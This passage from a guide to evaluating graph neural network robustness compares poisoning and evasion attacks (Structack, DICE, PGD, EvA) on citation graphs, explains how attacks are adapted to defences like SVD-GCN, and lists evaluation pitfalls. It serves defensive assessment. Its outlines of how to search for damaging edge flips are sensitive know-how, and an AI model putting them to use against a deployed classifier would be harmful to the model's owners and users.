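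These results suggest that an old copy of the database and a regular check of node degrees would expose the rival's and the contributor's attacks at 5%, but not the employee's. The library should therefore also limit who can both read the model's parameters and edit citations.

### PubMed, where time matters more

On PubMed, the attacks that no other attack beats on both measures are:

| Attack | Minutes | Accuracy (%) | Extra points lost per extra minute |
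|---|---|---|---|
| Structack, degree and communities | 1.70 | 84.79 | – |
| Structack, PageRank and communities | 1.90 | 84.54 | 1.25 |
| DICE | 3.07 | 83.32 | 1.04 |
| PGD | 1,569.55 | 82.58 | 0.0005 |

DICE is an option again because it did more damage here than any version of Structack and took only three minutes. PGD did 0.74 points more damage than DICE, or about 117 of the 15,774 test papers, but took 26 hours longer. That gain is uncertain because the results for DICE varied by ±2.6 points.

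With a large enough GPU, PGD would probably take 7 to 13 hours. It would take about 7 hours if its running time grows 37-fold from Cora to PubMed, as in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, and about 13 if it grows 63-fold, like the number of node pairs.

A rival with only the citation list can't run DICE or PGD, which makes two slower versions of Structack worth considering again. PageRank with distance lowers accuracy to 84.20% in eight minutes, and PageRank with Katz similarity lowers it to 84.08% in 93 minutes. The extra 85 minutes gain only 0.12 points, or about 19 papers, so this rival would probably choose the faster version. None of the attacks stays hidden at 5% on PubMed.

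### Adding newer attacks

This example shows the method, but its figures are too old for a current assessment. The contributor's result would probably change most. MetaDist's published loss on Cora is more than twice the 6.61 points in the example, but it was measured under different conditions, so the library would have to run the attack itself. It could also run Metacon, from Yoon and colleagues.

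The employee could use the attack in *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025), which uses an evolutionary search instead of gradients. EvA starts with many random lists of edge flips. It applies each list to the graph and measures the victim's accuracy, then joins parts of the most damaging lists to form new ones. It also replaces some flips at random, mostly with flips next to nodes that the model still classifies correctly. After many rounds, the attacker uses the most damaging list.

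EvA lowered accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack. It needs only the model's predictions and the correct classes of the attacked nodes, so an owner can run it on a defended model without computing gradients. It stores each candidate attack as a list with one number per edge change allowed by the budget, so a 5% attack on Cora takes only 253 numbers per list.

The published tests cover only evasion. Testing poisoning would require retraining the victim model for every list, which could take a long time even on a small graph.

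Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that EvA kept improving with more lists and more rounds, while PR-BCD gained little from larger blocks or more steps. So when plotting strength against time, the owner should record the accuracy under EvA at several stopping times instead of plotting a single point.

### Repeating the tests with a defence

Hussain and colleagues tested no defences, so the library would need new runs for step 5. It should start with the same attacks and then adapt at least one of them to the defence.

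The defence SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified version that keeps only the strongest patterns, which filters out many false edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that attacks such as Nettack waste edits on edges that the filter removes. Gradients computed through the filter are unstable, so they replaced it with weights that estimate how much of each edit would survive filtering, and used these weights to choose the edits. Changing 2% of Cora-ML's edges this way reduced the defended model's accuracy to below 24%.

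This attack took about three days to develop. A first working attack on GCN-Jaccard, which deletes edges between papers with few words in common, took half an hour. An owner with less time can start with the attacked graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues published. If one of them removes the benefit of a defence, the owner doesn't need to design a new attack. If a defence withstands them all, that is only weak evidence that it works, because SVD-GCN would have partly withstood a collection that lacked the graphs made to attack it.

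### Mistakes and how they show in the results

Without a random baseline, almost any attack seems to work. In the 2021 results, MinMax lowered accuracy on Polblogs by 9.6 points, but random edges lowered it by 11.1. On Cora-ML, MinMax lowered accuracy by 1.7 points and random edges by 2.9. A table that shows some damage from every attack but omits random edits should therefore raise doubts. A simple attack such as L¹D-RND is a good additional baseline. Ngo and colleagues found that it beat random edits in 84% of their comparisons.

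Unequal tuning is harder to spot. One sign is an undefended GCN that scores lower on the clean graph than it does in other papers. Another is a well-known attack that does much less damage than usual. When Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned the undefended GCN as carefully as the defences, almost half of the defences were less robust than the GCN. They also found that tuning the attack matters, since Metattack can become weaker when its surrogate trains with Adam, a popular optimiser, instead of plain gradient descent.

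Tuning can also change which attack looks strongest. When Ngo and colleagues tuned GIN and GraphSAGE, L¹D-RND's success rate against them fell by 9.15 points on average, and it dropped almost three places in the ranking of seven attacks. Their benchmark also tuned some models more thoroughly than others, trying 2,187 combinations of settings for the GCN, 48 for GNNGuard and only six for GCN-Jaccard. An assessment should report how many combinations it tried for each model, so that readers can judge whether a weak defence was tuned enough.

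Some attacks run out of memory or time on large graphs, and averaging only the attacks that finish can make those graphs look safer than they are. The four informed attacks in the 2021 experiment lowered accuracy on Cora by 5.8 points on average. On PubMed the average was 2.9 points, but it covers only three attacks because Metattack did not finish. Wu and colleagues later measured a loss of 8.1 points for Metattack on PubMed, and including it would raise the average to about 4.2.

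The blank cell matters even more when the owner reports results separately for each attacker. Without Metattack, the contributor's strongest attack on PubMed would be Structack, with a loss of 2.4 points, less than a third of the loss Wu and colleagues measured. The owner should keep the row, state why the run failed and try again on a larger machine, since an attacker may have one.

People who treat a failed attack as proof of safety often conclude that a model is "robust" even though every attack in the table was computed on an undefended GCN. When Mujkanovic and colleagues adapted their attacks to seven defences, measured robustness fell by 40% on average. A loss of exactly zero, like GNNGuard's on Chameleon, is also suspicious, because the model may have discarded the graph. Comparing it with the classifier that ignores the edges would show whether it has. In evasion tests, a model can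 also look perfectly robust by memorising the clean graph. Akhondzadeh and colleagues avoid this by training on only part of the graph.

Accuracy can fall at least as far as it did in the attack test, and a stronger attack might lower it further. A certificate guarantees a minimum accuracy. If the strongest attack tested leaves 75% of predictions correct and a certificate guarantees 50%, the worst-case accuracy is between 50% and 75%, and the owner should report both numbers.

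Such guarantees can shrink quickly as the attacker is allowed more changes. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports results for classifying whole graphs instead of nodes. The certified model was 77.8% accurate with no changes. The share of graphs with a guaranteed correct answer was 47.4% when the attacker could change five edges, 10.2% with ten and zero with 15. The zero means only that the method could prove nothing, so an attacker with 15 edits might still do little damage.
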